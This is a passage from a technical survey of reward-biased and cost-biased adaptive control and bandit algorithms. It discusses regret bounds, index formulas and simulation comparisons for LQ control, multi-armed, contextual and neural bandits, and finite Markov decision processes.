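Campi and Kumar divided the directions of the combined vector $(x_t,u_t)$ into excited ones, in which information accumulates without limit, and unexcited ones. Except for a set of true systems with zero volume, the least-squares estimate converges, and its limit is correct in the excited directions. They constructed a comparison model that uses the least-squares estimate in the excited directions and the true parameters in the others. This model converges to the true parameters, and its squared error exceeds the minimum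 by only a bounded amount. As the bias grows, the comparison model therefore eventually scores better than every model whose optimal cost is too high by a fixed margin.

Campi and Kumar's weight $\mu_t$ must tend to infinity more slowly than $\log t$. This limit is much stricter than the one for Markov chains because a wrong controller can be unstable here, making the state grow at every step. Campi and Kumar showed that the controller is far from optimal in at most a constant times $\mu_t$ of the first $t$ steps. If each such step doubles the state, $c\log t$ of them multiply it by $t^{0.69c}$, which could ruin the average cost. If the number of such steps grows more slowly than $\log t$, the state is multiplied by a factor that grows more slowly than any positive power of $t$. They proved that the state stays bounded on average and that the average cost reaches the optimum, but suspected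 that their restriction on the weight was very conservative.

The restriction makes recovery slow. With $\mu_t=\sqrt{\log t}$, the controller in Campi's example escapes at about step 150 if the first noise value is 1.5. If that value is 2.5, the weight has to reach 4.9, which takes about $4\times10^{10}$ steps. The theorem does not strictly cover this example, because it requires the true system to lie in the interior of the set, and Campi's candidates form a line segment, which has no interior. The example still illustrates that an asymptotic guarantee does not limit how long recovery can take.

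Campi and Kumar also assumed that the controller observes the whole state. Prandini and Campi, in *A Self-Optimizing Adaptive LQG Control Scheme for Input-Output Systems* (2000), treated systems described only by their inputs and outputs. They added a term to keep the estimate from changing too quickly.

### Betting on the best

Campi's 1997 paper also proposed a way to favour low costs without a weight, called the "bet on the best" principle. The controller keeps a set of models that the data have not yet falsified, adopts the one with the lowest $J^*$ and applies its optimal policy. If the average cost turns out higher than the model predicts, the model is falsified and the controller adopts another. If the prediction holds, the policy is optimal for the true system, because its cost equals the lowest $J^*$ in a set that includes that system.

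Campi proved that this achieves the optimal average cost under two conditions, and the proof is not limited to linear systems. The set must eventually retain the true model for good, and it must reject any sequence of models whose policies cost more than predicted. For a linear system with a one-dimensional state, both conditions hold if the set contains the models whose squared error exceeds the minimum by at most

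$$\Big(\log\sum_{s<t}x_s^2\Big)^r,\qquad 1<r<2.$$

The set is wide enough to contain the true model because $r > 1$, and narrow enough to exclude models that predict badly because $r < 2$.

*Adaptive Control of Linear Time Invariant Systems* (Bittanti and Campi, 2006) formalized the principle in an overview of cost-biased control and argued that it can succeed where the usual weighted term fails to achieve optimality. The paper's guarantee was still asymptotic, as *Efficient Optimistic Exploration in Linear-Quadratic Regulators via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Abeille and Lazaric, 2020) points out.

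### Penalty and constraint

In 2011 Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Csaba Szepesvári constructed a confidence set that contains the true system at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$, and used it to derive a regret bound. Fisher and Annaswamy (2026), in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, describe the result as a reformulation of the cost-biased approach under a new name, "optimism in the face of uncertainty". The algorithm, OFULQ, controls the system as if the model in the set with the lowest optimal cost were the true one. It changes the model only when the determinant of the matrix that records the accumulated information has doubled since the last change, so the number of changes over $T$ steps grows like $\log T$.

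Write $\theta$ for the pair $(A,B)$ and $\hat\theta_t$ for the least-squares estimate. The two forms of optimism are then:

| | Penalized | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | minimize $V_t(\theta)+\mu_tJ^*(\theta)$ | minimize $J^*(\theta)$ subject to $V_t(\theta)\le V_t(\hat\theta_t)+\beta_t$ |
| Chosen by the engineer | the weight $\mu_t$ | the margin $\beta_t$, through $\delta$ |
| Role of fit | every loss of fit counts against a model | fit counts only at the edge of the set |

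In *The Reward Biased Method*, Mete, Singh and Kumar interpret the penalized problem as the Lagrangian of the constrained one, with the multiplier fixed at $1/\mu_t$ instead of computed from the data. Any solution of the penalized problem also solves a constrained problem whose margin equals that solution's excess error. However, a solution of the constrained problem may not solve the penalized problem for any weight, because $J^*$ is not convex. In Campi's example with a first noise value of 1.5, widening the margin moves the constrained estimate smoothly down from $a=1$, but raising the weight makes the penalized estimate jump from 1 to 0.36, and no weight produces an estimate of 0.6.

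The constraint makes it possible to bound regret, the total cost minus $T$ times the optimal average cost. When the set contains the true system, the chosen model's $J^*$ is no higher than the true system's. Regret then comes mainly from errors in predicting the next state. Large errors occur in directions with little data, and each one supplies data in that direction, so the sum of squared errors grows no faster than a power of $\log T$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the errors, and therefore the regret, is at most of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. This was the first such bound for the problem.

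### Combining the two forms

Mete, Singh and Kumar (2022), in *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*, keep both the penalty and the constraint. Whenever the determinant doubles, their algorithm minimizes

$$V_t(\theta)+\alpha_0\sqrt T\,J^*(\theta)$$

over the models in the confidence set, where $T$ is the planned number of steps and $\alpha_0$ is a constant.

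The chosen model need not be optimistic, since the penalty on poor fit can outweigh a lower cost. But it must score at least as well as the true system, whose squared error is within $\beta_T$ of the minimum, so its $J^*$ exceeds the true one by at most $\beta_T/(\alpha_0\sqrt T)$. Over $T$ steps, this adds at most $\beta_T\sqrt T/\alpha_0$ to the regret. The constraint controls the prediction errors as in the 2011 proof, and the total regret is again of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

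Without the constraint, the model's squared error could exceed the minimum by an amount of order $\sqrt T$, and a rough version of the same argument would give only a $T^{3/4}$ regret bound. Mete and colleagues leave open the regret of the original, unconstrained estimator.

The comparison used four simulated systems, with 50 runs of 500 steps each. Input perturbation follows the least-squares model and adds noise to the input. StabL is OFULQ with added noise in the early steps, and Thompson sampling draws a model at random from around the estimate. The table gives average regret.

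| System | RBMLE | Augmented | Input perturbation | OFULQ | StabL | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable Laplacian | 3,233 | 3,233 | 3,251 | $1.2\times10^6$ | $1.8\times10^6$ | $4.2\times10^{10}$ |
| Large transients | 5,930 | 5,930 | 5,955 | $5.4\times10^{12}$ | $1.9\times10^{10}$ | $2.8\times10^{13}$ |
| Drone | 16,144 | 16,135 | 16,164 | $2.1\times10^{12}$ | $1.2\times10^9$ | $1.1\times10^{20}$ |
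| Boeing 747 | 540,297 | 528,805 | 540,248 | $4.9\times10^6$ | $1.4\times10^7$ | $8.2\times10^{11}$ |

A regret of $10^{12}$ after 500 steps means that the state became extremely large in at least some runs, and a few such runs can dominate the average. Mete and colleagues conjecture that temporary instability is the cause. OFULQ chose models at the edge of the confidence set, while the penalized methods usually stayed well inside it, close to the least-squares estimate. RBMLE and the augmented version mostly chose the same model, so the constraint was seldom active.

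These results are good evidence that strong optimism can be ruinous, but weak evidence that the cost term helps. With $\alpha_0=0.01$ and $T=500$, the weight on $J^*$ was only 0.22, or $\alpha=0.11$ on the log-likelihood scale, a tenth of what the controller in Campi's example would need to escape. Every run also began with 50 steps of a stabilizing controller plus random noise, which reduces the risk of getting stuck. The comparison doesn't include least squares with neither a cost term nor added noise. Input perturbation, which has no cost term, came within 0.6% of RBMLE on all four systems.

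### Computation, dimension and instability

Fisher and Annaswamy object that the optimistic approach requires repeated non-convex optimization, that the 2011 regret bound grows exponentially with the dimension of the system, and that the state can become very large in practice.

The optimization is hard because $J^*$ depends on $A$ and $B$ through the Riccati equation, and the penalized form has the same difficulty. Mete and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which may stop at a local minimum. In 2019 Alon Cohen and colleagues replaced the problem with a convex one. Their bound is polynomial in the dimension, though the exponent may be as high as 16. Their method must start with either a stabilizing controller or a very accurate estimate.

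Abeille and Lazaric give the controller an imaginary extra input that represents the choice of model. They limit its average size to what the confidence set allows, then replace this limit with a penalty weighted by a multiplier. At the optimal multiplier, the penalized and constrained versions of this extended problem have the same optimal value. Their algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of a solution by solving on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ Riccati equations, and regret remains of order $\sqrt T$. Unlike RBMLE, the method computes the multiplier from the data.

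The exponential dependence on dimension comes from the bound on the state. In the 2011 analysis, which Mete and colleagues reuse, this bound is a logarithmic factor raised to the power $n+m+1$ for $n$ states and $m$ inputs. The drone has four states and two inputs, so the power is 7, and the regret bound contains the square of the state bound. Abeille and Lazaric avoid the exponential dependence by first running an identification phase of fixed length. The explicit dimension factor in the regret of their constrained algorithm is then $(n+m)\sqrt n$.

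StabL responds to the third objection, but the noise it adds early on doesn't always help. In simulations by Mete and colleagues, StabL's regret was more than 1,000 times lower than OFULQ's on the drone but nearly three times as high on the Boeing 747.

Many researchers have instead returned to certainty equivalence with fading noise. In this problem, the extra cost of a slightly wrong model is proportional to the square of its error. If the noise has variance $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$, it directly adds a total cost of order $\sqrt T$. The information it supplies grows like $\sqrt t$, so the squared error falls like $1/\sqrt t$, and the total cost of these errors is also of order $\sqrt T$. In 2020 Max Simchowitz and Dylan Foster proved that this method has the best possible dependence on $T$ and nearly the best on dimension. Optimism is therefore not needed to achieve this rate, but Abeille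 and Lazaric argue that it can explore more efficiently, because uniform noise also probes directions that are already well known or barely affect the cost.

Fisher and Annaswamy propose a method in the same family. A fast inner loop makes the system follow a stable reference model, while a slower outer loop learns the parameters and updates the reference. They prove regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, and stability even when the exploratory signal is zero. They assume that the input can correct every unknown part of the dynamics and that the engineer knows a suitable reference model. In simulations where the initial controller did not stabilize the system, their method had much lower costs than other certainty-equivalent methods.

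The best possible rate also depends on what the engineer knows beforehand. Liu (2026), in *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets*, considers a known family of possible systems and controllers that receive only noisy outputs. If the cost depends only on outputs and inputs, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is bounded, logarithmic or a power of $T$ no greater than $\sqrt T$. It is bounded when every system in the family has the same optimal controller. Otherwise, it is logarithmic if the information separating two systems shrinks no faster than the squared difference between their optimal controllers, and larger if the information shrinks faster. Liu attains these rates with model estimates and bounded probing signals, without a cost bias.

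## Reward-biased bandit algorithms

In linear-quadratic control, comparing candidate models requires solving a Riccati equation for each. A bandit has no state, and its optimal value is the largest mean among its arms, so a few lines of algebra give the reward-biased estimate. In *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning*, Mete, Singh and Kumar trace this result to a 1981 report by Becker and Kumar on Bernoulli arms, which pay 1 or 0. In *Exploration Through Reward Biasing*, Liu and colleagues extended it to other reward distributions and worked out how fast the bias weight should grow.

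### One score per arm

Suppose there are $K$ arms. The joint estimate chooses means $m_1,\dots,m_K$ to maximize

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log L_j(m_j)+\alpha(t)\max_i g(m_i),$$

where $L_j$ is the likelihood of the rewards from arm $j$ and $g$ is an increasing function. As written, this is one problem over all the arms together. But the learner can take the two maxima in either order, so it can first give the whole bonus to one arm $i$, find the best means under that assumption, and then compare the results for different $i$. While $i$ is fixed, the bonus affects only $m_i$, and every other arm's best estimate is its ordinary sample average. Subtracting the unbiased maximum of the log-likelihood, which is the same for every $i$, leaves a score for each arm:

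$$\max_m\{\log L_i(m)+\alpha(t)\,g(m)\}-\max_m\log L_i(m).$$

Apart from the time $t$, this depends only on arm $i$'s own history, so RBMLE is an index policy here. The split requires a separate parameter for each arm. The two-model example from 1982 did not have this, because each model there fixed both success rates at once. The value term must also be added, because the arms stay coupled if it is subtracted.

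For Gaussian rewards with variance $\sigma^2$, let $p$ be the average of an arm after $N$ pulls. Its log-likelihood is $-N(m-p)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant, and Liu and colleagues use $g(m)=m/\sigma^2$. Multiplying through by $\sigma^2$ and completing the square gives

$$\alpha m-\frac N2(m-p)^2=\alpha\Big(p+\frac{\alpha}{2N}\Big)-\frac N2\Big(m-p-\frac{\alpha}{N}\Big)^2.$$

The best choice is $m=p+\alpha/N$, which makes the last term zero. Dividing what remains by $\alpha$ gives the Gaussian index, $p+\alpha/(2N)$. The estimate rises by $\alpha/N$, but the index rises by only half as much because the penalty for the worse fit cancels the other half.

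The same steps work for any distribution in the one-parameter exponential family if $g(m)$ is its natural parameter. Below, $H(q)=-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)$ is the entropy of a coin flip that lands heads with probability $q$, and $\tilde p$ is the smaller of $p+\alpha/N$ and 1.

| Rewards | $g(m)$ | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | $\log\frac{m}{1-m}$ | $N\,[H(p)-H(\tilde p)]$ |
| Gaussian | $m/\sigma^2$ | $p+\frac{\alpha}{2N}$ |
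| Exponential | $-1/m$ | $N\log\frac{Np}{Np+\alpha}$ |

In each case the biased estimate is the average reward the arm would have if its pulls had yielded $\alpha$ more units of reward in total. When $N$ is large, all the indices rank arms by approximately $g(p)+\alpha/(2Nv)$, where $v$ is the variance of the rewards, despite their different forms.

In the Bernoulli case, the objective has no maximum when an arm has had fewer than $\alpha$ failures, so the arm's score should be infinite and the learner should pull it. The published formula instead sets $\tilde p=1$ and gives the score $N\,H(p)$, which is zero after a single pull. With $\alpha=4.6$, an arm with 60 successes in 100 pulls scores 2.3, so a learner applying the formula literally would neglect an arm it had pulled only once.

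### A bonus that shrinks like 1/N

The usual UCB index for Gaussian rewards with unit variance is $p+\sqrt{2\log t/N}$. At $t=1000$, with $\alpha=\log t$, the two bonuses are:

| Pulls of the arm | RBMLE bonus | UCB bonus | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.345 | 1.18 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

At this time, the UCB bonus equals 3.7 standard errors however often the learner has pulled the arm. The RBMLE bonus falls from about 1.1 standard errors to about a third of one as the pulls increase, so it is not a confidence bound. After 100 pulls, an arm's average falls below its true mean by more than the RBMLE bonus over a third of the time, but by more than the UCB bonus only about once in 10,000 times.

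Because its bonus declines faster, RBMLE pulls suboptimal arms less often. Either algorithm stops choosing an arm whose mean is $\Delta_a$ below the best roughly when the arm's bonus drops below $\Delta_a$. This takes about $2\log t/\Delta_a^2$ pulls for UCB and about $C_\alpha\log t/(2\Delta_a)$ for RBMLE with $\alpha(t)=C_\alpha\log t$. Under RBMLE, the arm therefore adds about $\tfrac12C_\alpha\log t$ to the regret, regardless of its gap.

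That can't hold for every problem if $C_\alpha$ is fixed. Lai and Robbins proved that a rule with logarithmic regret in all problems must incur regret of at least about $(2\sigma^2/\Delta_a)\log T$ from each inferior Gaussian arm. For gaps below $4\sigma^2/C_\alpha$, this is more than the RBMLE learner would incur. With a fixed coefficient, the learner explores too little when the best arms are close together, and in some problems its regret must grow faster than $\log T$.

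### The gap in the regret bound

Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two best arms. Liu and colleagues proved that if $C_\alpha\ge256\sigma^2/\Delta$, then

$$\text{regret}(T)\le\sum_{a}\Big(2C_\alpha\log T+\frac{2\pi^2}{3}\Delta_a\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. The proof depends on a simple relation between the bonus and the error in an average. Write $x=\sqrt{8\sigma^2\log t/N}$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that an average over $N$ pulls is off by more than $x$ is at most $2/t^4$, which is small enough to ignore except for a constant in the bound. The bonus is proportional to the square of this width:

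$$\frac{C_\alpha\log t}{2N}=\frac{C_\alpha}{16\sigma^2}\,x^2.$$

The best arm's index therefore falls below its true mean by at most $x-C_\alpha x^2/(16\sigma^2)$. The squared term offsets the error when the arm has few pulls and $x$ is large, and $x$ is itself small once the arm has many pulls. The bound is largest between these cases, where it equals $4\sigma^2/C_\alpha$, and the condition on $C_\alpha$ keeps this maximum below $\Delta/64$.

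Once an inferior arm has had $2\alpha(t)/\Delta_a$ pulls, its bonus is $\Delta_a/4$ and its average is too high by at most $\Delta_a/8$, so its index is more than half a gap below the best mean. The best arm's index is higher, however few pulls that arm has had. Multiplying the number of pulls by $\Delta_a$ gives the first term of the bound. The factor 256 is loose, but the comparison with the Lai–Robbins bound shows that a coefficient of order $\sigma^2/\Delta$ isn't just an artefact of the proof.

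With the Gaussian index, this guarantee holds for any rewards whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. For Bernoulli arms, Liu and colleagues prove a similar logarithmic bound whose coefficient grows like $1/\Delta^2$.

### Estimating an unknown gap

A learner that knew $\Delta$ would already know a good deal about the problem. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate it as the learner goes along. At each step, the algorithm computes an interval for every arm,

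$$p_i\pm\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(K+2)\log t}{N_i}},$$

and checks whether the lower end of one interval lies above the upper ends of all the others. The distance by which it does so is the estimate $\hat\Delta$, which is zero while the top intervals overlap. The weight is then

$$\alpha(t)=\min\Big\{\frac{256\sigma^2}{\hat\Delta},\;\beta(t)\Big\}\log t,$$

where $\beta(t)$ grows slowly without limit. In the experiments $\beta(t)=\sqrt{\log t}$.

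With high probability $\hat\Delta$ is no larger than $\Delta$, so the first quantity in the braces is at least as large as the theorem requires. The second starts small and rises until it passes the first. The regret is still eventually logarithmic, but the bound allows the learner to choose a suboptimal arm at every step up to the time $T_0$ when $\beta(t)$ first reaches $256\sigma^2(K+2)/\Delta$.

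### Simulations with ten arms

Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on nine problems, three for each type of reward. Each problem had ten arms and a horizon of 100,000 steps, and they averaged the results over 100 trials. The gap between the two best arms was 0.01 in seven problems and 0.005 in the other two.

The competing algorithms included Thompson sampling, UCB and refinements of UCB such as KL-UCB, MOSS and Bayes-UCB. Information-directed sampling (IDS) weighs the expected loss from a pull against what the pull would reveal about which arm is best, and VIDS approximates IDS with less computation. The knowledge-gradient rules use one-step lookahead.

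RBMLE had the lowest mean regret in all nine problems. The table gives results for the first problem of each type.

| Rule | Bernoulli, mean | Exponential, mean | Gaussian, mean | Gaussian, median | Gaussian, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBMLE | 264 | 180 | 731 | 263 | 2,108 |
| VIDS | 450 | 243 | 775 | 544 | 1,517 |
| Thompson sampling | 427 | 209 | 933 | 876 | 1,305 |
| UCB | 1,810 | 1,505 | 1,412 | 1,396 | 1,675 |

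RBMLE's lead is clear in the Bernoulli problem but not in the Gaussian one, because its regret there varied so much between trials. The mean regret has a standard error of about 83, nearly twice RBMLE's advantage over VIDS.

The three best Gaussian arms had means of 0.67, 0.66 and 0.65, so staying on the second-best arm for 100,000 steps gives a regret of 1,000, and staying on the third-best gives 2,000. RBMLE's regret was 160 at the 25th percentile, 1,141 at the 75th and 2,108 at the 90th. The spread arises because, in at least a quarter of the trials, the learner seems to have settled on the wrong arm for most of the run, which is the failure that reward bias is meant to prevent. UCB almost never did this, but its extra exploration added to its regret in every trial.

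The weight explains why. With $\sigma=1$ and $\Delta=0.01$, the theorem requires a coefficient of at least 25,600, but the cap $\sqrt{\log t}$ limits it to about 3.4 at the end of the run. The estimated gap $\hat\Delta$ would have had to exceed 75 to bring the coefficient below the cap, and the true means were all below 1. The adaptive part of the algorithm therefore had no effect in the Gaussian problems, and the simulations tested the rule $\alpha(t)=(\log t)^{1.5}$, which reaches 39 at the horizon.

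A weight of 39 is too small for the learner to recover from some fairly common bad luck. After 1,000 pulls, the best arm's average has about a 10% chance of being at least 0.03 below the second-best arm's true mean. Once the second arm's average is accurate, the learner returns to the best arm only if $\alpha/(2\cdot1000)$ exceeds this deficit, which requires a weight of at least 60. Without such bad luck, the small weight keeps regret low. Each of the nine inferior arms adds about half of 39 to the regret, for a total of 176, which is close to the regret in the better trials.

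The theorem's recommended weight would have performed far worse on average. At 25,600 times $\log T$, it is about 295,000, so the bonus after 10,000 pulls would still be near 15. The learner would pull all ten arms almost equally often and lose about 10,800, more than seven times as much as UCB. The theoretical bound on this loss is about 5.3 million, although playing the worst arm at every step would lose only 26,000. The adaptive version has no useful guarantee here either, since $T_0$ has about 41 billion digits.

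The theorem guarantees logarithmic regret in the long run if the weight is sufficiently large. In the simulations, a far smaller weight often does very well over 100,000 steps, but it risks occasionally staying on a slightly inferior arm for a long time. Neither result shows that a single weight achieves both the long-run guarantee and the strong performance over 100,000 steps.

The computing-time results don't depend on this. With 70 Bernoulli arms, an RBMLE decision took about 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 11 for KL-UCB and 670 for IDS, which has to estimate integrals by sampling. Thompson sampling was faster than RBMLE, at 0.06 milliseconds. Unlike MOSS and Bayes-UCB, RBMLE doesn't need the horizon in advance.

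### Linear contextual bandits

Separate estimates for each arm are wasteful when arms share features. In a linear contextual bandit, the learner sees a vector $x_{t,a}$ of $d$ features for each arm $a$ before choosing, and the arm's mean reward is $\theta_*^\top x_{t,a}$ for an unknown vector $\theta_*$. One pull then provides information about many arms. Hung and colleagues choose $\theta$ to maximize

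$$-\frac12\sum_{s<t}(r_s-\theta^\top x_s)^2+\alpha(t)\max_a\theta^\top x_{t,a}-\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $x_s$ and $r_s$ are the features and reward of the arm played at step $s$. The value term is the best reward available in the current round, and the last term keeps $\theta$ from becoming too large. The squared error is the Gaussian log-likelihood, but the regret bound also covers other noise with similarly light tails.

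Exchanging the two maxima works as before. With $V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}x_sx_s^\top$ and $\hat\theta_t$ the regularized least-squares estimate, arm $a$ scores

$$\hat\theta_t^\top x_{t,a}+\frac{\alpha(t)}2\,x_{t,a}^\top V_t^{-1}x_{t,a}.$$

Hung and colleagues call this rule LinRBMLE. Each arm still gets one score, but the score now uses data from all the arms. If each arm has only its own separate feature, then apart from $\lambda$, $V_t$ counts each arm's pulls and the formula reduces to the Gaussian index. The standard alternative, LinUCB, uses a multiple of the width $w=\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}$ as its bonus, while LinRBMLE uses a multiple of $w^2$.

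The contexts can change in any way from round to round, so there may be no fixed gap to absorb errors. The proof charges them to regret instead. Let $w_*$ be the width for the best arm and $w_t$ the width for the arm the learner plays. With high probability, the loss in one round is at most

$$\Big(Gw_*-\frac{\alpha(t)}2w_*^2\Big)+Gw_t+\frac{\alpha(t)}2w_t^2,$$

where $G$ is of order $\sqrt{d\log T}$. The bracket is at most $G^2/(2\alpha(t))$, however little the learner knows about the best arm. The last two terms involve only the arms it plays, and each pull reduces the width in that direction, so the sum of $w_t^2$ over all rounds is only of order $d\log T$.

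The first part is large when the weight is small, and the last part is large when the weight is large. With $\alpha(t)=\sqrt t$ they balance, and regret is of order $d\sqrt T\log T$, which matches the best bound for LinUCB. With $\alpha(t)=\log t$, the sum of the first parts would grow in proportion to $T$, making the bound too weak to be useful.

Hung and colleagues ran this version with $\alpha(t)=\sqrt t$ and no tuning, on problems with ten arms and three features. The table shows total regret after 30,000 steps over 50 trials in one problem with fixed contexts. GPUCB-Tuned is a UCB rule whose bonus Hung and colleagues tuned for each experiment, and LinTS is Thompson sampling for linear rewards.

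| Rule | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinRBMLE | 186 | 179 | 275 |
| GPUCB-Tuned | 90 | 79 | 198 |
| LinUCB | 541 | 15 | 3,047 |
| VIDS | 1,220 | 45 | 940 |
| LinTS | 1,343 | 1,358 | 1,678 |

The pattern is the reverse of the one in the ten-armed Gaussian problem. Here LinRBMLE has higher typical regret than LinUCB or VIDS but no disastrous trials. Hung and colleagues attribute this robustness to the form of the bonus. The size of the weight is probably at least as important, because $\sqrt t$ reaches 173 by the end, five times what $(\log t)^{1.5}$ would give. LinUCB ran with its coefficient fixed at 1. A larger coefficient would probably have prevented some of its worst trials and raised its median regret, so the comparison partly reflects the choice of settings.

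With 200 arms and 300 features, LinRBMLE took 4.5 milliseconds per decision, slightly less than LinUCB and about a sixtieth of the time VIDS took.

Hung and colleagues extended the method to generalized linear models, in which the mean reward, such as a click probability, is an increasing function of $\theta_*^\top x$. The biased estimate then has no closed-form expression, so the learner must solve an equation for each arm in every round. The regret is still of order $\sqrt T\log T$.

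### Neural contextual bandits

*Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* replaces the linear function with a neural network $f(x;\theta)$ that predicts the reward from the features. For each arm $a$, the biased parameters maximize

$$\sum_{s<t}\big(r_sf(x_s;\theta)-b(f(x_s;\theta))\big)+\alpha(t)f(x_{t,a};\theta)-\frac{m\lambda}2\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the network's initial parameters, $m$ is its width, and $b$ determines the assumed reward distribution, which the actual rewards need not follow. For example, $b(z)=z^2/2$ gives the Gaussian likelihood.

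No formula gives the maximum, so Hung and Hsieh propose two approximations. NeuralRBMLE-GA runs gradient ascent on this objective separately for each arm and then compares the scores. NeuralRBMLE-PC trains one network without the value term. To imitate the linear solution, it then shifts the parameters for each arm in the direction that raises that arm's predicted reward. The shifts are larger in directions with little data. The learner plays the arm with the highest prediction after its shift.

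Both have regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors and a measure of the problem's effective dimension, when $\alpha(t)$ is proportional to $\sqrt t$. The proof treats a very wide network as nearly linear in its parameters, which is accurate only near $\theta_0$. The value term pulls the parameters away from $\theta_0$, so its weight must be large enough for exploration but small enough to preserve the approximation. A wider network makes this easier, but the width the proof requires grows at least as fast as $T^{16}$ for the first algorithm and $T^{21}$ for the second. For the 15,000 steps of the main experiments, $T^{16}$ is about $7\times10^{66}$, while the networks in the experiments had a width of 100.

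Hung and Hsieh turned six classification datasets into bandits by treating each class as an arm and giving a reward of 1 for choosing the correct one. NeuralUCB and NeuralTS are the neural versions of UCB and Thompson sampling. The table gives mean regret over ten runs on four of the datasets.

| Algorithm | Adult | Covertype | MNIST | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralRBMLE-GA | 3,125 | 4,328 | 1,558 | 335 |
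| NeuralRBMLE-PC | 3,201 | 4,825 | 2,198 | 818 |
| NeuralUCB | 3,155 | 4,698 | 2,080 | 555 |
| NeuralTS | 3,179 | 4,813 | 2,586 | 578 |
| LinRBMLE | 3,122 | 4,930 | 11,852 | 3,194 |

NeuralRBMLE-GA had the lowest regret on five of the six datasets and practically tied with LinRBMLE on Adult. Its results also varied little between runs. NeuralRBMLE-PC, which needs less computation, beat NeuralUCB on only one dataset, and by less than 1%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, LinRBMLE chose the wrong class in about 79% of rounds, compared with about 10% for NeuralRBMLE-GA.

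NeuralRBMLE-GA's advantage in computing time is less certain. On Covertype, it took 1.7 seconds per step and NeuralUCB took 9.9, but NeuralUCB spent 9.7 of those inverting a large matrix. In the regret experiments, NeuralUCB and NeuralTS used only the matrix's diagonal, which takes almost no time to invert. These versions are therefore much faster than the timings suggest, and their cruder estimate of uncertainty may also have raised their regret.

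It is also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the value term. Hung and Hsieh set $\alpha(t)=\nu\sqrt t$ and searched over $\nu$ from 1 down to $10^{-5}$. At the lowest value, the weight reaches only about 0.001 by the end of the run. They also compared weights of the form $t^n$ on MNIST, and the results favoured $\sqrt t$. But neither that test nor the main comparison includes the same network without exploration, which is the certainty-equivalent learner that the bias is supposed to improve on.

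## Regret bounds for Markov decision processes and the Maximize to Explore algorithm

A bandit learner can score each arm separately. In a Markov decision process, an action also affects later states, so the natural counterpart of an arm is a whole policy. In *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, Mete and colleagues used policy scores to bound the regret of Kumar and Becker's method in systems with finitely many states and actions.

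### An index for every policy

Their algorithm works in episodes, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of an episode it counts how often it has taken each action $u$ in each state $x$. Write $n(x,u)$ for this count and $\hat p(x,u)$ for the observed frequencies of the next states. A policy $\pi$ then gets the score

$$I(\pi)=\max_\theta\Big\{\alpha J(\theta,\pi)-\sum_{x,u}n(x,u)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p(x,u)\,\|\,\theta(x,u)\big)\Big\},$$

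and the learner follows the policy with the highest score until the episode ends. The sum equals the amount by which the log-likelihood of $\theta$ falls short of the maximum. The winning policy is therefore the optimal policy of the reward-biased estimate, and the index only changes the order of the two maximizations, as it did for arms.

This exchange gave a quick formula for bandit arms, but it doesn't for Markov decision processes, because a system with 20 states and 20 actions has about $10^{26}$ deterministic policies. Mete and colleagues instead searched for the estimate with extended value iteration, which treats the choice of transition probabilities as part of the choice of action. They note in *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning* that this search may miss the global maximum, and they call efficient computation an important open problem.

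### Logarithmic regret and its constants

Let $|X|$ and $|U|$ be the numbers of states and actions, $p_{\min}$ the smallest nonzero transition probability, and $\Delta_{\min}$ the difference in average reward between the best policy and the best of the inferior ones. The bias weight is

$$\alpha(t)=a\log\big(t^b|X|^2|U|\big),\qquad b>2,\quad a>\frac{|X|^3|U|}{2\,p_{\min}\Delta_{\min}}.$$

The lower limit on $a$ makes the value term's advantage for an optimal policy larger than the true model's shortfall in log-likelihood. With high probability, the true model's log-likelihood is below the maximum by at most $|X|^3|U|/(2p_{\min})$ times the logarithm in $\alpha(t)$. The optimal policy's advantage is at least $\alpha\Delta_{\min}$ over any inferior policy whose reward the learner has estimated accurately.

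The learner can then choose an inferior policy only while it has too little data on some state and action that the policy uses. The number of visits needed to rule the policy out is proportional to $\alpha$, and so to $\log T$. Because the episodes double in length, there are about $\log_2T$ of them, and starting each one in an unfavourable state adds at most a constant to the regret. Total regret is therefore of order $\log T$.

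The constants are very large. If $a$ is a fixed multiple of its lower limit, the coefficient of $\log T$ in the bound grows like

$$\frac{|X|^8|U|^2}{p_{\min}\Delta_{\min}^3}.$$

Even with two states, two actions and $p_{\min}=\Delta_{\min}=0.1$, $a$ has to exceed 800. The proof also uses a constant that measures how strongly errors in the transition probabilities affect a policy's average reward. If that constant is 1, the proof cannot rule out any inferior policy before about step 380 million, even with the most favourable $a$. The learner also has to know $\Delta_{\min}$ to choose the weight. The paper gives no way to estimate it during the run, although Liu and colleagues had done so for bandits.

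Mete and colleagues compared RBMLE with UCRL2, which acts on the most optimistic model in a confidence set, and with TSDE, a form of Thompson sampling. They generated the outcomes of every state and action beforehand and used the same outcomes for all three algorithms, so that none could benefit from luck. RBMLE had the lowest regret in all three test systems, including a random one with 20 states and 20 actions.

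These runs used a weight of $10\log t$. If every transition in the 20-state system is possible, $p_{\min}$ is at most 0.05 and the theorem requires a coefficient of more than 3.2 million instead of 10. As with the Gaussian bandits, the simulations support a much smaller weight than the theorem requires.

### The Maximize to Explore objective

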